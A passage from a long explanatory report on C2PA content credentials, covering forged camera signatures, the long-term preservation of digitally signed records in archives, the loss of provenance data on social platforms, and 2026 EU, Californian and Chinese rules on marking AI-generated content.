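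C2PA's guidance calls conformance an "independent signal" that a product implements the standard correctly and meets a minimum level of security. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a program that relies largely on companies' own reports and examines neither how a product works nor its source code. They also found no defined security requirements for validators. C2PA has published such requirements for products that sign, so the two sides are partly talking about different products. But the Nikon and Pixel cases involved problems that validators failed to report, so the criticism seems right about validators.

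Requirements for signing products have not prevented forgery either. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) displayed an AI-generated image with credentials that identified it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app, the one with the highest rating. A YouTube video with forged credentials received the label "captured with a camera". The phone's secure hardware had kept the key secret, as designed, but it could not check whether the data it signed came from the camera. It relied on the phone's operating system for that, and an attacker can take over the operating system.

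Google appears to have removed the label from the video by hand, and Buchanan linked to another one. Software updates can fix some of the weaknesses he describes, but he argues that hardware flaws in phones already sold mostly can't be fixed. A forged signature from such a phone looks the same as a genuine one, so a court or newspaper with a doubtful Pixel photograph would still need the kind of evidence a forensic examiner collects.

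### What has changed since

Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the C2PA specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. Two additions in version 2.3 match their complaint about missing information. A signing program can now declare which version of the specification it used, and a program that checks an ingredient can record which version and trust list it checked against. Both are optional, and C2PA notes that validators can ignore a claim's version number.

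Version 2.3 still banned revocation lists, and it weakened protection by adding exclusion ranges to another of C2PA's hashing methods. Golaszewski and colleagues write that version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns. They want mandatory revocation checks, timestamps that nobody can swap, consistent validators, protection for the entire file and independent audits of certified products. Until C2PA has these, they advise against relying on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, though they call it a promising idea.

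C2PA's deployment guidance came out in July 2026, after the study and its revision, but mentions neither. It does advise buyers to ask vendors for a demonstration in the buyers' own workflow.

Apple's Reference Image feature, announced with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026, moves the first signature from the phone's software into the camera sensor. Gregory (2026) explains how it works in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* He worked on C2PA's study of possible harms, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

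1. The owner switches the camera into a special mode, in which the sensor signs its raw data together with an earliest possible capture time.
2. The phone's security chip signs the accompanying metadata, and a timestamp soon afterwards sets the latest possible time.
3. If the owner later wants a checkable picture, Apple's servers confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together, process the raw data as little as possible and add Apple's signature.

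The sensor signs the data before any other part of the phone handles it, so taking over the operating system shouldn't be enough to pass off an AI image as a photo. The two time limits also give the earliest and latest times the picture could have been taken, whereas C2PA's trusted timestamp gives only the latest. If one sensor's pictures begin to look physically implausible, Apple can revoke all of them.

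The feature has a narrower purpose than C2PA, since it shows what the sensor captured but doesn't record an editor's changes. Users also have to trust a single company's servers and a fraud check whose workings Apple keeps private. The sensor would sign a photograph of a screen just as it would sign one of a real street, and Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the fraud check looks for photographs of screens.

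### The manifest and the archival attributes

InterPARES asked for attributes that establish a record's identity and attributes that bear on its integrity. Suppose the flooded town issues its damage report as a PDF with a C2PA manifest. The table compares what an archivist would look for in that report with what C2PA provides.

| Archival attribute | Nearest equivalent in the manifest |
|---|---|
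| Author | No dedicated field; the signer is hardware or software |
| Writer | No dedicated field; the signer doesn't vouch for a name that someone typed in |
| Originator | The name of the program that made the claim, but not an account or address |
| Addressee | None |
| Action or matter | None; C2PA's "actions" are technical steps such as cropping |
| Dates | Claimed time of signing and trusted timestamp, both optional; none for receipt or filing |
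| Archival bond | Links to ingredients, or a shared manifest for a folder of files |
| Attachments | Ingredients, if a program combined them in one file |
| Office that handled the matter | None |
| Office that keeps the official record | None |
| Annotations | An action for added markup, new in version 2.3 |
| Technical modifications | Actions such as conversion and resizing |

The manifest is best at recording technical modifications, for which archivists often had to rely on whatever the staff remembered to write down. It records little about who issued a file or what business it belongs to. A validator could show that a certain program produced the town's report by Tuesday and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the mayor issued it or that it belongs to the claim for flood relief. InterPARES found a similar imbalance in office systems.

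An ingredient link also differs from an archival bond. The link connects a file to the material someone made it from, such as the crop to the phone's picture. An archival bond connects a letter to its reply, even though neither contains any part of the other. Without that bond, someone could present a genuine report from one dispute as part of another, and every signature would still pass.

C2PA lets organisations define their own assertions, so the town could add a file number and an addressee, but other people's validators would probably not be able to interpret them. It may be easier for the town's clerk to enter the manifest's unique identifier in the register, next to the file number. This would link the register's record of the business to the manifest that protects the bytes.

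### Naming makers and protecting sources

C2PA deliberately left people out of the core specification. Earlier versions allowed named individuals and digital credentials describing them. In January 2024, version 2.0 removed these features and introduced a trust list for hardware and software. The change limits what a signature can show about authorship, but it also means a camera doesn't have to identify the person using it.

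The claim signature belongs to the vendor of the hardware or software, not to the person who used it. A separate specification, *Identity Assertion* (2024), lets named people or organisations who want credit add a signed statement about their part in making the file. A later version makes this statement independent of the program that produced the claim, so readers can check it separately. The mayor could sign the damage report as its author, which would fill the first gap in the table.

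Identity is optional in the C2PA standard, but not always in practice. Masnick, writing on the technology blog Techdirt in August 2026, retells an invented but realistic scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it, and she enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. Later she records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to investigative reporters anonymously. The details she gave the software could identify her, even though she never used AI.

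A manifest can also expose someone without naming them. If two photographs carry the same device-specific certificate, a reader can infer that they came from the same phone, and one of them may already be public under the owner's name. Apple's method avoids this in the finished picture by putting the same signature on every Reference Image and keeping the device-specific data in the version on the owner's phone. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a review for the World Privacy Forum, points to another risk, which is that others could store and use C2PA metadata as a new source of data.

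Archives have dealt with this conflict by keeping a record's attributes in a separate profile, so they can record who wrote a letter and still give readers a copy without the name. An embedded manifest has no such separation, because everyone who receives the file receives the same data.

C2PA's closest equivalent is redaction. A newspaper could check the filmmaker's manifest privately, redact the assertions that identify her, and publish the footage with its own identity assertion. Readers would then rely on the newspaper's word about its source, as they did before manifests existed. But the filmmaker must trust the newspaper to redact those assertions before it publishes, and redaction doesn't change any copies she has already sent to someone else.

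## Can signed provenance outlast its certificates and file formats?

In the late 1990s, long before C2PA existed, governments began to accept digital signatures in place of handwritten ones, and national archives soon had to decide what to do with the signed records. *The Digital Signature Dilemma* (Blanchette, 2006) explains how preserving these records conflicts with verifying their signatures. Archivists keep a digital document readable by converting it to a newer format before the software for the old one disappears. Conversion changes the file's bits, and a signature check fails if even one bit has changed, whether an archivist or a forger changed it. An archive that converts a signed file therefore invalidates its signature, but if it keeps the original format, it may end up with a validly signed document that nobody can open.

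Suppose the flooded town's clerk signs the damage report in March 2026, and the regional government checks the signature the same day. Twenty years later, the town and the regional government dispute the relief money, and a judge wants to check the signature again. Most records are never checked again, but Blanchette points out that, apart from preserving institutional memory, the only reason to archive them is to make such a check possible.

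### Why old signatures stop working

Blanchette describes three kinds of decay that can set in between the two checks:

- Weakening cryptography: mathematicians find better attacks and computers get faster, until someone can work out the clerk's private key and forge her signature.
- Lost software: the judge needs a program that can still carry out the check, and vendors may have stopped supporting it years ago.
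- Format conversion: the archive has replaced the original PDF with something newer, so the signature no longer matches.

A signature can become doubtful even if nobody has forged anything. Maniatis and Baker (2002), in *Enabling the Archival Storage of Signed Documents*, show this with an invented author, Jane Grammatical, who signs a manifesto against split infinitives on 12 July 2001, using a certificate valid for a year. After it expires, an organisation that favours split infinitives works out her private key, signs a contradictory manifesto, and claims that she wrote it in 2001. A reader can't tell which of the two she signed. In the same story, a burglar steals the certification authority's key in November 2001 and can then issue backdated certificates, so Jane's certificate becomes suspect while her own key is still secret.

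Nobody can predict how long a signature scheme will stay secure, and AI has made this harder. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It also reports a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither attack affects any system now in use.

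Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks AI could hardly have become good at this at a better time, because the world is just moving from older signature schemes to ones that resist quantum computers and can still reject the weak candidates. This helps future signatures more than existing ones, since an archive can't ask an official who has died to sign again.

### What the national archives decided

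In 2000 the US National Archives and Records Administration let agencies keep either documents showing that a signature had been valid at signing or everything needed to check the signature again, including the hardware and software. It thought the documents suited long-lived records better, because hardware and software become obsolete. For permanent records, it also required any readable version to include the signer's printed name and the date of signing, so that the name would survive if the signature were lost.

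In 2001, Canada's national archives said they would continue to infer authenticity from a record's place in an organisation's files and from the organisation's reliance on those files. They would not recheck signatures after a transfer or preserve any trace of signatures made under the government's existing system.

The National Archives of Australia advised agencies in 2004 to consider how likely a record was to end up in court. If the risk was low or average, an agency could just record which certificate and algorithm the signer had used, and when someone had applied or successfully checked the signature. If the risk was high, it should keep the certificates, revocation lists, timestamps and audit information for the life of the record. The National Archives itself would not recheck the signatures on records it received, saying it could not obtain and store every component of every signature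 scheme.

Blanchette reduces these policies to three options.

| Option | What the archive needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the signature checkable | Certificates, revocation records and working software for as long as the record matters | Freedom to convert the signed file |
| Drop the signature | Almost nothing | One piece of evidence about the record |
| Record the result of a check | A note of who signed, when, and whether the signature was valid | The reader's ability to repeat the check |

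Blanchette finds that recording the result of the signature check fits archival practice and theory best. The archive checks the signature when the record arrives, writes down the result, and relies on its own custody from then on. *TRUSTER Preservation Model* (Stančić, 2018), a later InterPARES study, reports that earlier InterPARES projects also recommended this approach. Stančić adds that it works only if readers trust whoever keeps the recorded result, and warns against discarding signatures because a court might not believe that an archive had discarded them in good faith.

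An archive can ease the dilemma by keeping the signed original next to the converted copy. Checking a signature requires the original bits and the right algorithm, but not a program that can display the document. In 2046 the judge could check the signature on the old PDF and read the converted copy. The signature wouldn't show that the two have the same content, so the judge would also need the archive's record of the conversion, which the InterPARES requirements already call for.

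More recent official guidance doesn't settle on one option either. In August 2026, the Federal Agencies Digital Guidelines Initiative (FADGI), a group of US agencies, published *TCR4CAP* (2026) as a draft for comment. Its contributors came from the Library of Congress, the Smithsonian Institution and several outside organisations, but not from the National Archives. Much like the Australian policy, the draft tells institutions to choose methods in proportion to the claim, the risk and their resources. It says that those using signatures need a procedure for failed checks and expired signatures. The EU's eIDAS regulation, which has applied since 2016, treats preserving a signature and archiving a document as separate activities with different technology. This makes the law clearer, but someone still has to show that the readable document is the one that was signed.

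Engineers had tried to keep the signature checkable. Under one European proposal, commercial archives would maintain old computers, or programs imitating them, so that people could open and check a file on the kind of system it was made for. Blanchette doubted that this could work on a large scale. Another idea was to put a document into a standard form before signing it. Email needs this because Windows, Mac and Unix systems have used different invisible characters to end a line, so a message that moves between them would otherwise fail its check even if nobody had tampered with it. But the standard form will eventually become obsolete, like any other format.

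### Renewing a signature with timestamps

Weakening cryptography has a better technical remedy. An archive can put a new trusted timestamp around an old signature while the old one is still sound. The European standard for this defines four levels of protection, each of which encloses the one before. Stančić reports that one Croatian authority issues certificates for two years and another for five, while timestamps typically last between five and twenty. With invented dates in those ranges, the clerk's report might have this history:

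| Date | Step | Protection lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2026 | The clerk signs the report | March 2028, when her certificate expires |
| 9 March 2026 | A time-stamping authority timestamps the signature | March 2034 |
| 10 March 2026 | The archive adds the certificates and evidence that nobody had revoked them | March 2034 |
| 10 March 2026 | The archive obtains an archival timestamp covering everything so far | March 2036 |
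| June 2035 | A second archival timestamp, with stronger cryptography, covers all of this | June 2045 |
| June 2044 | A third archival timestamp covers all of this | June 2054 |

In 2046 the judge's expert starts with the newest timestamp and works inwards. The third archival timestamp is still valid and shows that everything inside it existed in June 2044. The second was still valid on that date, so it shows that its contents existed in June 2035. The first was still valid in June 2035, so it shows that the signature and the evidence about the certificates existed in March 2026, when the clerk's certificate was in force. Someone who breaks her key in 2040 can produce a valid signature, but not a timestamp that places it in 2026.

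The method depends on never missing a renewal. If the archive forgets until 2037, the first archival timestamp will have expired, and a forger who has broken the authority's key could have made a false one with the same date. A new timestamp would show only that the package existed in 2037. Stančić notes that tracking these expiry dates could be difficult for an archive with a large collection of signed records. Archives can save work by combining the digests of many files and timestamping the result once, but they still have to make each renewal on time.

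Renewing timestamps also doesn't solve the format problem. Blanchette thinks it makes the problem worse, because each new timestamp adds another layer around bits that the archive is not allowed to change. If an archive renews timestamps for thirty years but loses the ability to display the PDF, it will have strong evidence that the file is genuine but no way to read it.

### Someone has to keep the keys

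A more basic objection to relying on signatures for long-term integrity is that the keys used to check them also need protection. To check a signature, a reader needs the signer's public key and has to know when that key was valid. If a forger can replace the public key in the reader's records, the forger's own signatures will pass. An archive can therefore use signatures to detect tampering with a document only if it protects its list of keys from tampering.

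Maniatis and Baker accept that timestamps alone aren't enough. Their design, KASTS, adds a Key Archival Service to the time-stamping service. When a certification authority adopts a new master key, it deposits the public half with the service, which regularly timestamps a snapshot of its collection. A reader in 2046 could look up the key the authority was using in March 2026, use it to check the clerk's certificate, and then check her signature. The simplified design assumes that the service is trustworthy and will last forever. Maniatis and Baker acknowledge this and add ways to detect cheating by the service.

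The objection is correct, but moving the problem still helps. A few master keys can support millions of signatures, and they aren't secret, so libraries in several countries could keep copies and compare them. Keeping that many copies of every signed document would be much harder. A harder problem is that nobody may notice when a private key leaks, so the records can show only when its owner believed it was secret.

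Blanchette compares digital signatures to DNA evidence, which was reputed to be irrefutable until the O. J. Simpson trial in 1995. The defence succeeded by attacking the paperwork on how the samples were collected, moved and stored. A digital signature likewise depends on certificates, revocation lists and audit trails that someone must be able to account for.

### TrustChain's three case studies

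Stančić's team looked at how three institutions in Croatia and Sweden were handling these problems in 2016 and 2017. None had taken any steps to preserve their signatures.

The first case concerned retirement fund records from a defunct Croatian system called e-Regos. The country's Financial Agency had taken over the records and stored the signed originals offline. Although the agency had issued the certificates itself as the certification authority, it could no longer validate the signatures because nobody had kept the old revocation lists and certificate chains. People could still use the information in the records through an online database. The researchers suggested changing the law to require the agency to preserve the database instead, and then allow it to dispose of the originals.

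The Croatian Tax Administration had the same problem with signed records going back to 2006. It hadn't recorded whether the signatures were valid when the records arrived, so it couldn't rely on a note either.

In Region Skåne, in southern Sweden, medical records made up about 80% of the regional archive. Staff copied information from each signature into the metadata but didn't check whether the signature was valid. They also kept the records in the original systems in case anyone needed the signature. This looks like Blanchette's third option without the validity check. A note that a doctor's name was on a signature is much weaker evidence than a note that someone checked the signature and found it valid.

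Three institutions are too few to show how common such neglect is, and some of the researchers worked for organisations that supplied the cases. Still, the files concerned people's pensions, taxes and health, and the institutions holding them had a legal duty to keep records.

### A shared ledger of checks

The team's answer was TrustChain, a design for a ledger that an international alliance of archives would run together. It extends the practice of recording a check so that readers don't have to trust a single archive. Suppose the town's archive takes in the clerk's report:

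1. The archive's software checks the signature with the certification authority. If the signature is invalid, the process stops.
2. The software computes a hash from the signature and the document, and puts it in an entry with the time and perhaps some descriptive details.
3. One of the participating archives gathers this entry and others into a block.
4. The other archives check the signatures again and vote. If most of them agree that every entry is valid, the block joins the ledger.
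5. Each block contains a hash of the previous one, and so do the signed votes.

In 2046 the judge's expert would find the entry, recompute the hash from the stored report, and compare it with the one in the entry. A match would show that the report and its signature are the ones the archives accepted in 2026. To change the entry, someone would have to rewrite every later block and obtain the private keys of the archives that had voted on them. When a signature algorithm becomes weak, the archives use a stronger one for their next votes, and the new blocks protect the old ones, so nobody has to renew each record's timestamp.

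Stančić compares the ledger's strength to that of its strongest link, the latest block. This is true of the votes, but not of the hash, computed in 2026, that connects the clerk's report to its entry. If the hash function became so weak that a forger could make a different report with the same digest, stronger votes in 2046 wouldn't help. The archives would have to hash the documents again before that happened, which is the kind of renewal the design was meant to avoid. Every archive also asks the same certification authority, so the votes protect against a dishonest archive but not against a mistake by the authority.

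Some critics thought TrustChain overcomplicated existing timestamping schemes. Stančić replied that the team knew of no timestamping service that preserved information about certificate validity. That is fair, since these services timestamp whatever they receive, but an archive can add the information itself before requesting the timestamp, as in the worked example. TrustChain's real advantages are that several institutions check validity and that nobody has to track thousands of expiry dates.

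The team admitted that the design had a serious weakness. Each archive's server used its own clock, which Stančić considered "certainly insufficient" for security. A suggested fix was to have an outside authority timestamp every block. In 2018 TrustChain still had no working prototype. It also needs the original bits, so it handles format conversion no better than a timestamp does.

A British project called ARCHANGEL did address conversion. According to Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the UK National Archives, two universities and the Open Data Institute tested a shared ledger between 2017 and 2019. For one trial, they developed a way to detect tampering in videos regardless of the codec, the method used to compress them. An archive could therefore convert a video without the change being flagged as tampering. The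 size of the ledger's blocks limited the trial to 256 minutes of footage. Running such a ledger permanently would take several institutions, ideally far apart, with enough staff to maintain it.

### The Arizona image and C2PA

Signed media can have problems much sooner than pension records. The image from the pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State, who oversees elections, validated in January 2025 but failed a year later in two widely used validators, Adobe's Inspect and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify. Golaszewski and colleagues say expired certificates are partly why some signed media have become impossible to verify, sometimes within months.

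They compare this with how long US rules require people to keep certain records:

| Type of record | Minimum retention |
|---|---|
| Federal election records | 22 months |
| Political advertising files | 24 months |
| Certain financial records | 25 months |

A signature that fails after a year covers little more than half of even the shortest retention period. One image can't show how often this happens, but it shows that an election office can follow the new practice and still have a picture that fails its check before the law allows it to be discarded. Unless the validator clearly explains why an official picture failed, a voter may conclude that someone doctored it.

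C2PA has provisions for when a signer's certificate expires. A signing program can attach a trusted timestamp and a revocation check, which roughly match the first three steps in the clerk's history. Both are optional, and they must be added while the certificate is still valid. The timestamp is also a signature, so it becomes weaker evidence as cryptography improves, and someone has to take the later steps. An archive that receives a C2PA file should record the timestamp immediately, because a later holder could replace it without detection.

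C2PA can also handle format conversion. When an archive converts a signed photograph to a new format, its software can give the new file a new manifest, list the old photograph as an ingredient, and include the result of checking the old manifest. This is a machine-readable version of Blanchette's third option. The reader can no longer check the camera's signature against the picture and has to trust the archive's statement that it was valid. The archive's own signature will also expire, but the archive will presumably still exist and be able to sign again.

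### How libraries and archives are approaching C2PA

Since January 2025, a group led by the Library of Congress has been studying whether C2PA could be useful in digital preservation. In *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity*, Potter, Brador and Murray present fourteen "user stories" from the group, each phrased as a question. Several concern problems covered in this section, including what to do with incoming files that already have C2PA data, how to connect a derivative file with its original, how to certify that a copy made for online readers is accurate and complete, and how to show that a redacted record is authentic. The questions show what archivists need, but they aren't evidence that C2PA can provide it. When a reader commented that the group shouldn't promise too much, the Library replied that C2PA was only one way to document provenance.

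Murray and Sternfeld's February 2026 white paper, from the same group, treats C2PA as an extension of existing archival practice. Archives already document what they do to a file, but the documentation mostly stays in their own systems. When someone downloads a historical photograph and posts it elsewhere, the archive's catalogue is still correct, but people who see the post have no access to it. A manifest could go with the file and record that an archive made this copy, that AI helped process it, or that the archive had checked its integrity.

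The white paper also warns that an archive may lose control over checking and converting its provenance data if vendors apply and manage that data and nobody at the archive understands how. Another concern is that readers will mistake an automatic signal for an endorsement. Software can confirm that a signature is valid, but only someone who knows the material can tell that an AI "restoration" has given a face features it never had.

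FADGI's draft turns these concerns into a plan with six areas of work, from staff awareness and protection against tampering to whether provenance data will survive a change of system. Each area has four levels: plan, structure, standardise, and validate and verify. For tampering, an archive at the first level has worked out where an alteration would matter. At the second it routinely checks for alterations, and at the third it requires specific methods, such as C2PA's hard bindings. At the fourth it can show that those methods work, for instance by deliberately altering a test file and seeing whether the check detects the change. An archive can follow the plan without adopting C2PA, and the fourth level doesn't necessarily require an outside service.

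The draft tells institutions to identify "escape paths" for their provenance data in case a method stops being viable. One possible path is PREMIS, a standard that archives use to record what has happened to a digital object. An appendix shows where the same information would go in PREMIS and in C2PA. It includes these entries:

| Information | In PREMIS | In C2PA |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Event type and detail | Action and description |
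| When | Event date and time | Action date and time |
| AI software used | Linked agent | Software agent |
| Human oversight | Linked agent in the role of reviewer, with the outcome | Description, and possibly an AI disclosure |
| Source file | Linked object in the role of source | Ingredient or earlier manifest |
| Integrity | Fixity information, such as a hash | Content binding and signed claim |

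FADGI calls the table an illustration and is consulting the PREMIS editors about a more formal version. Most of the entries have a reasonable counterpart in PREMIS, so an archive could copy a manifest's history there and still read it when C2PA validators are no longer available. The integrity entry is the exception. An archive can copy a hash or a description of a signature, but anyone relying on the PREMIS record must trust the archive because they can't use the record to verify the camera's signature. It would therefore be wise to keep the original manifest as well. Under the draft, archives should also decide in advance which version takes precedence if the two disagree.

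Kate Murray of the Library of Congress worked on the user stories, the white paper and the FADGI draft, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. All three are also plans and proposals, and none describes an archive that has kept C2PA data usable through a change of format.

### Media that nobody is preserving

Almost every remedy described so far requires someone to act years after the signature. The newspaper may do this for its own copy of the resident's flood photograph, but the people who repost the picture won't renew its timestamps in 2035, and the platform hasn't promised to.

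The steps that software can finish at the moment of signing carry over most easily. The resident's phone can obtain a timestamp and attach evidence that its certificate is valid, without the resident needing to know about either. This could keep the manifest checkable long after the certificate expires, though not forever. It makes sense to require these steps for anything that will circulate without a keeper, even if an archive could manage without them.

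Storing old keys can carry over too, because it doesn't have to be done separately for each picture. C2PA, or a group of national libraries, could preserve every past version of the trust lists, along with the authorities' keys and revocation records. Someone who found the flood photograph in 2046 could then look up which authorities were trusted in 2026. The collection would be tiny compared with the media that depend on it.

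The archival practice of recording that a signature was checked works poorly for pictures reposted online. When an archive notes that a signature was valid in 2026, readers can find out who made the note and how the archive has kept it since. They can't do this for a caption saying "verified in 2026" under a reposted picture, which anyone could have typed. The Canadian policy helps even less, because it infers authenticity from a record's place in an organisation's files, and a picture on a social platform has no such place.

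Format conversion is a more urgent problem online than in an archive. An archive may convert a file once in a decade and record what it did, whereas a platform converts the flood photograph within seconds of upload and usually tells nobody. The platform is well placed to act like an archive because it has the original file with its manifest intact. It could check the signature, convert the picture, and sign a statement of what it found and changed. Readers would have to trust that statement, but they could at least see who made it.

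## How much provenance data is lost in ordinary copying, and who must keep it?

When a platform receives the newspaper's signed version of the flood photograph, its software usually turns the JPEG into pixels, shrinks the picture and writes a new JPEG. A program written without C2PA in mind doesn't copy the manifest into the new file, so the history can be lost without anyone at the platform intending to remove it. The platform could instead check the manifest and record what it does to the file.

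### How copying removes a manifest

Several routine steps have this effect:

- Re-encoding and resizing: the platform writes new files, often in several sizes for different screens. Even if the software copies the manifest across, its hard binding is a hash of the old bytes, so the check fails.
- Privacy filters: software that removes location data may crudely delete the signature as well.
- Content delivery networks: these companies keep copies of a website's pictures on servers close to its readers, and often re-encode them to save bandwidth. A newspaper can publish a signed file while its readers receive an unsigned one.
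- Format conversion: a program that turns a JPEG into a PNG or WebP file may carry over the pixels and nothing else.
- Screenshots: the phone makes a new picture of whatever is on the screen and never opens the original file, so nothing the signer does to the manifest can prevent the loss.

The way a person saves a file can also affect whether its provenance data survives. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test with Sora, OpenAI's video app. The app's download button kept a video's Content Credentials, but right-clicking the same video and choosing "Save as" produced a file without them. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere could remove the metadata that platforms use for labels.

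### Never attached, removed, or not shown

A picture can reach a reader without visible provenance data because nobody attached any, someone removed it on the way, or the platform has it but doesn't display it. These cases look the same to the reader but have different remedies. Camera makers and AI companies have to attach the data, everyone who copies the file has to preserve it, and platforms have to show it. Most published figures measure only one of these cases or mix them together.

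The lowest figure comes from Metawatch, a crawler that IPTC uses to check the metadata of pictures on websites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of the 6,845 images analysed (0.22%) had a manifest. Thirteen of the manifests were valid, one belonged to a file that had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate. Four of the 15 images were on IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. No camera maker had signed any, although an Adobe manifest could contain an earlier one from a camera.

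IPTC's figure of 0.22% shows how rarely a reader of such sites would have found a manifest to check. It is not a survival rate, because nobody knows how many of the 6,845 images ever had a manifest. The 15 manifests found could be all there ever were, or 1% of 1,500. The single altered file is little help in estimating losses, because the crawler can't detect that a server has removed a manifest entirely. The share rose from 0.09% in May 2026 to 0.22% in June, but with so few images, one or two websites could account for the change.

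A test of whether platforms remove manifests has to start with a file known to have one. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video wasn't real. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content," did not mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to open.

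A test of one clip can't show how often platforms remove provenance data from photographs, or from videos made with other tools. The test was slightly unfair to Meta and Pinterest, which had promised to label AI images but not video. Still, the same result on eight platforms is good evidence that removal was normal for video in October 2025. YouTube's result also shows that a platform can disclose something about a file's origin and still discard the evidence, so viewers have to trust the platform.

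### Why the labels depended on the platform

For its first audit of AI labels, published in October 2025, Indicator uploaded 516 posts containing AI images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with the AI tool in its own app.

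The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Results also varied with the AI tool and the device used for the upload.

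IPTC (2026) partly explains the pattern. OpenAI and Google both state in a C2PA manifest that a file is AI-generated, but they use different versions of the specification. Meta AI puts the same statement in an IPTC metadata field, without Content Credentials, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. The table shows which statements three of the platforms detected.

| | OpenAI's manifest | Google's manifest | Meta AI's metadata field |
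|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pinterest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instagram | Apparently not | Apparently not | Sometimes |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three companies' statements, which would produce a score of 67% if Indicator used the tools about equally. Google's files therefore still carried their data when they reached Pinterest, but Pinterest's software couldn't interpret it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms do read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

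IPTC recommends that AI companies write the statement in both the ordinary metadata field and the signed data, so that more platforms will find it. This takes little effort and would probably raise the scores. However, anyone can edit the ordinary field, so a platform that treats the two as equally reliable loses the main advantage of a signature.

Indicator's percentages don't measure how much provenance data survived, because a platform can read a manifest, add a label and discard the manifest, or keep the manifest and add no label. The audits tested only AI content, mostly from companies that had promised to mark it, and not photographs from cameras that sign their images. All of these measurements predate August 2026, when the first European and Californian duties began to apply.

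### What the law requires in December 2026

| Who has the duty | What they must do | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU: providers of AI systems new to the market | Mark output in a machine-readable form | 2 August 2026 |
| EU: providers of systems already on the market | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| California: AI providers | Add a hidden disclosure and offer a free tool to check it | 2 August 2026, amended on 30 September |
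| California: large online platforms | Detect and show provenance data, and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
| California: websites that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a system that omits the disclosure | 1 January 2027 |
| California: makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Add a hidden disclosure by default | Devices first produced for sale from 1 January 2028 |
| China: organisations and individuals | Not delete, alter or conceal labels on AI content | Already in force |

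The marking duty in Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act covers synthetic audio, images, video and text. Young and colleagues note that it applies as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content and the state of the art. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave existing systems four extra months to comply. That period has just ended. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that companies don't have to go back and mark content that was in circulation before 2 August, though the European Commission recommends it where feasible, so plenty of unmarked AI content will legally remain online.

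The Commission also published a code of practice in June 2026, with practical steps for complying with Article 50. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance. Article 50 applies to providers of AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use them. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written text on matters of public interest. Article 50 doesn't require social platforms to keep a provider's mark. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks such as deceptive AI content, and the Commission's election guidance names provenance as a key way to do so, but this is much less specific than a ban on stripping provenance data.

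California has such a ban. The state passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, extended it in 2025 and amended it twice on 30 September 2026. One of the amending laws, SB 1000, took effect immediately, and its text, published by CalMatters (2026), covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public in California can use. The act previously covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. The hidden disclosure must include a unique identifier, the provider, the system and its version, the time and date, and whether the system created or altered the content. This requirement applies to images, video and audio but not to text. A provider who breaks the law owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

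The other new law, AB 2713, revises the duties of social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a platform must detect provenance data, tell users whether an AI system or a capture device made the content, and let them inspect the details. It must not, "to the extent technically feasible, knowingly strip" the data or a digital signature from anything that people upload or download. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes a ban on deleting digital watermarks. If that refers to AB 2713, it overstates the law, which covers only knowing removal by large platforms of data that follows widely adopted standards.

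The 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), sets the duties for makers of capture devices. A new phone or camera will have to record its maker, model and version, and the time. These duties also apply only as far as they are technically feasible and follow widely adopted standards.

China's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated and AI-edited media, require providers to attach marks, keep logs and add conspicuous labels to content that could mislead people. According to Young and colleagues, the rules also forbid organisations and individuals to delete, alter or conceal those labels. This ban covers people whom California's rules do not, such as someone who crops out a label before reposting a picture.

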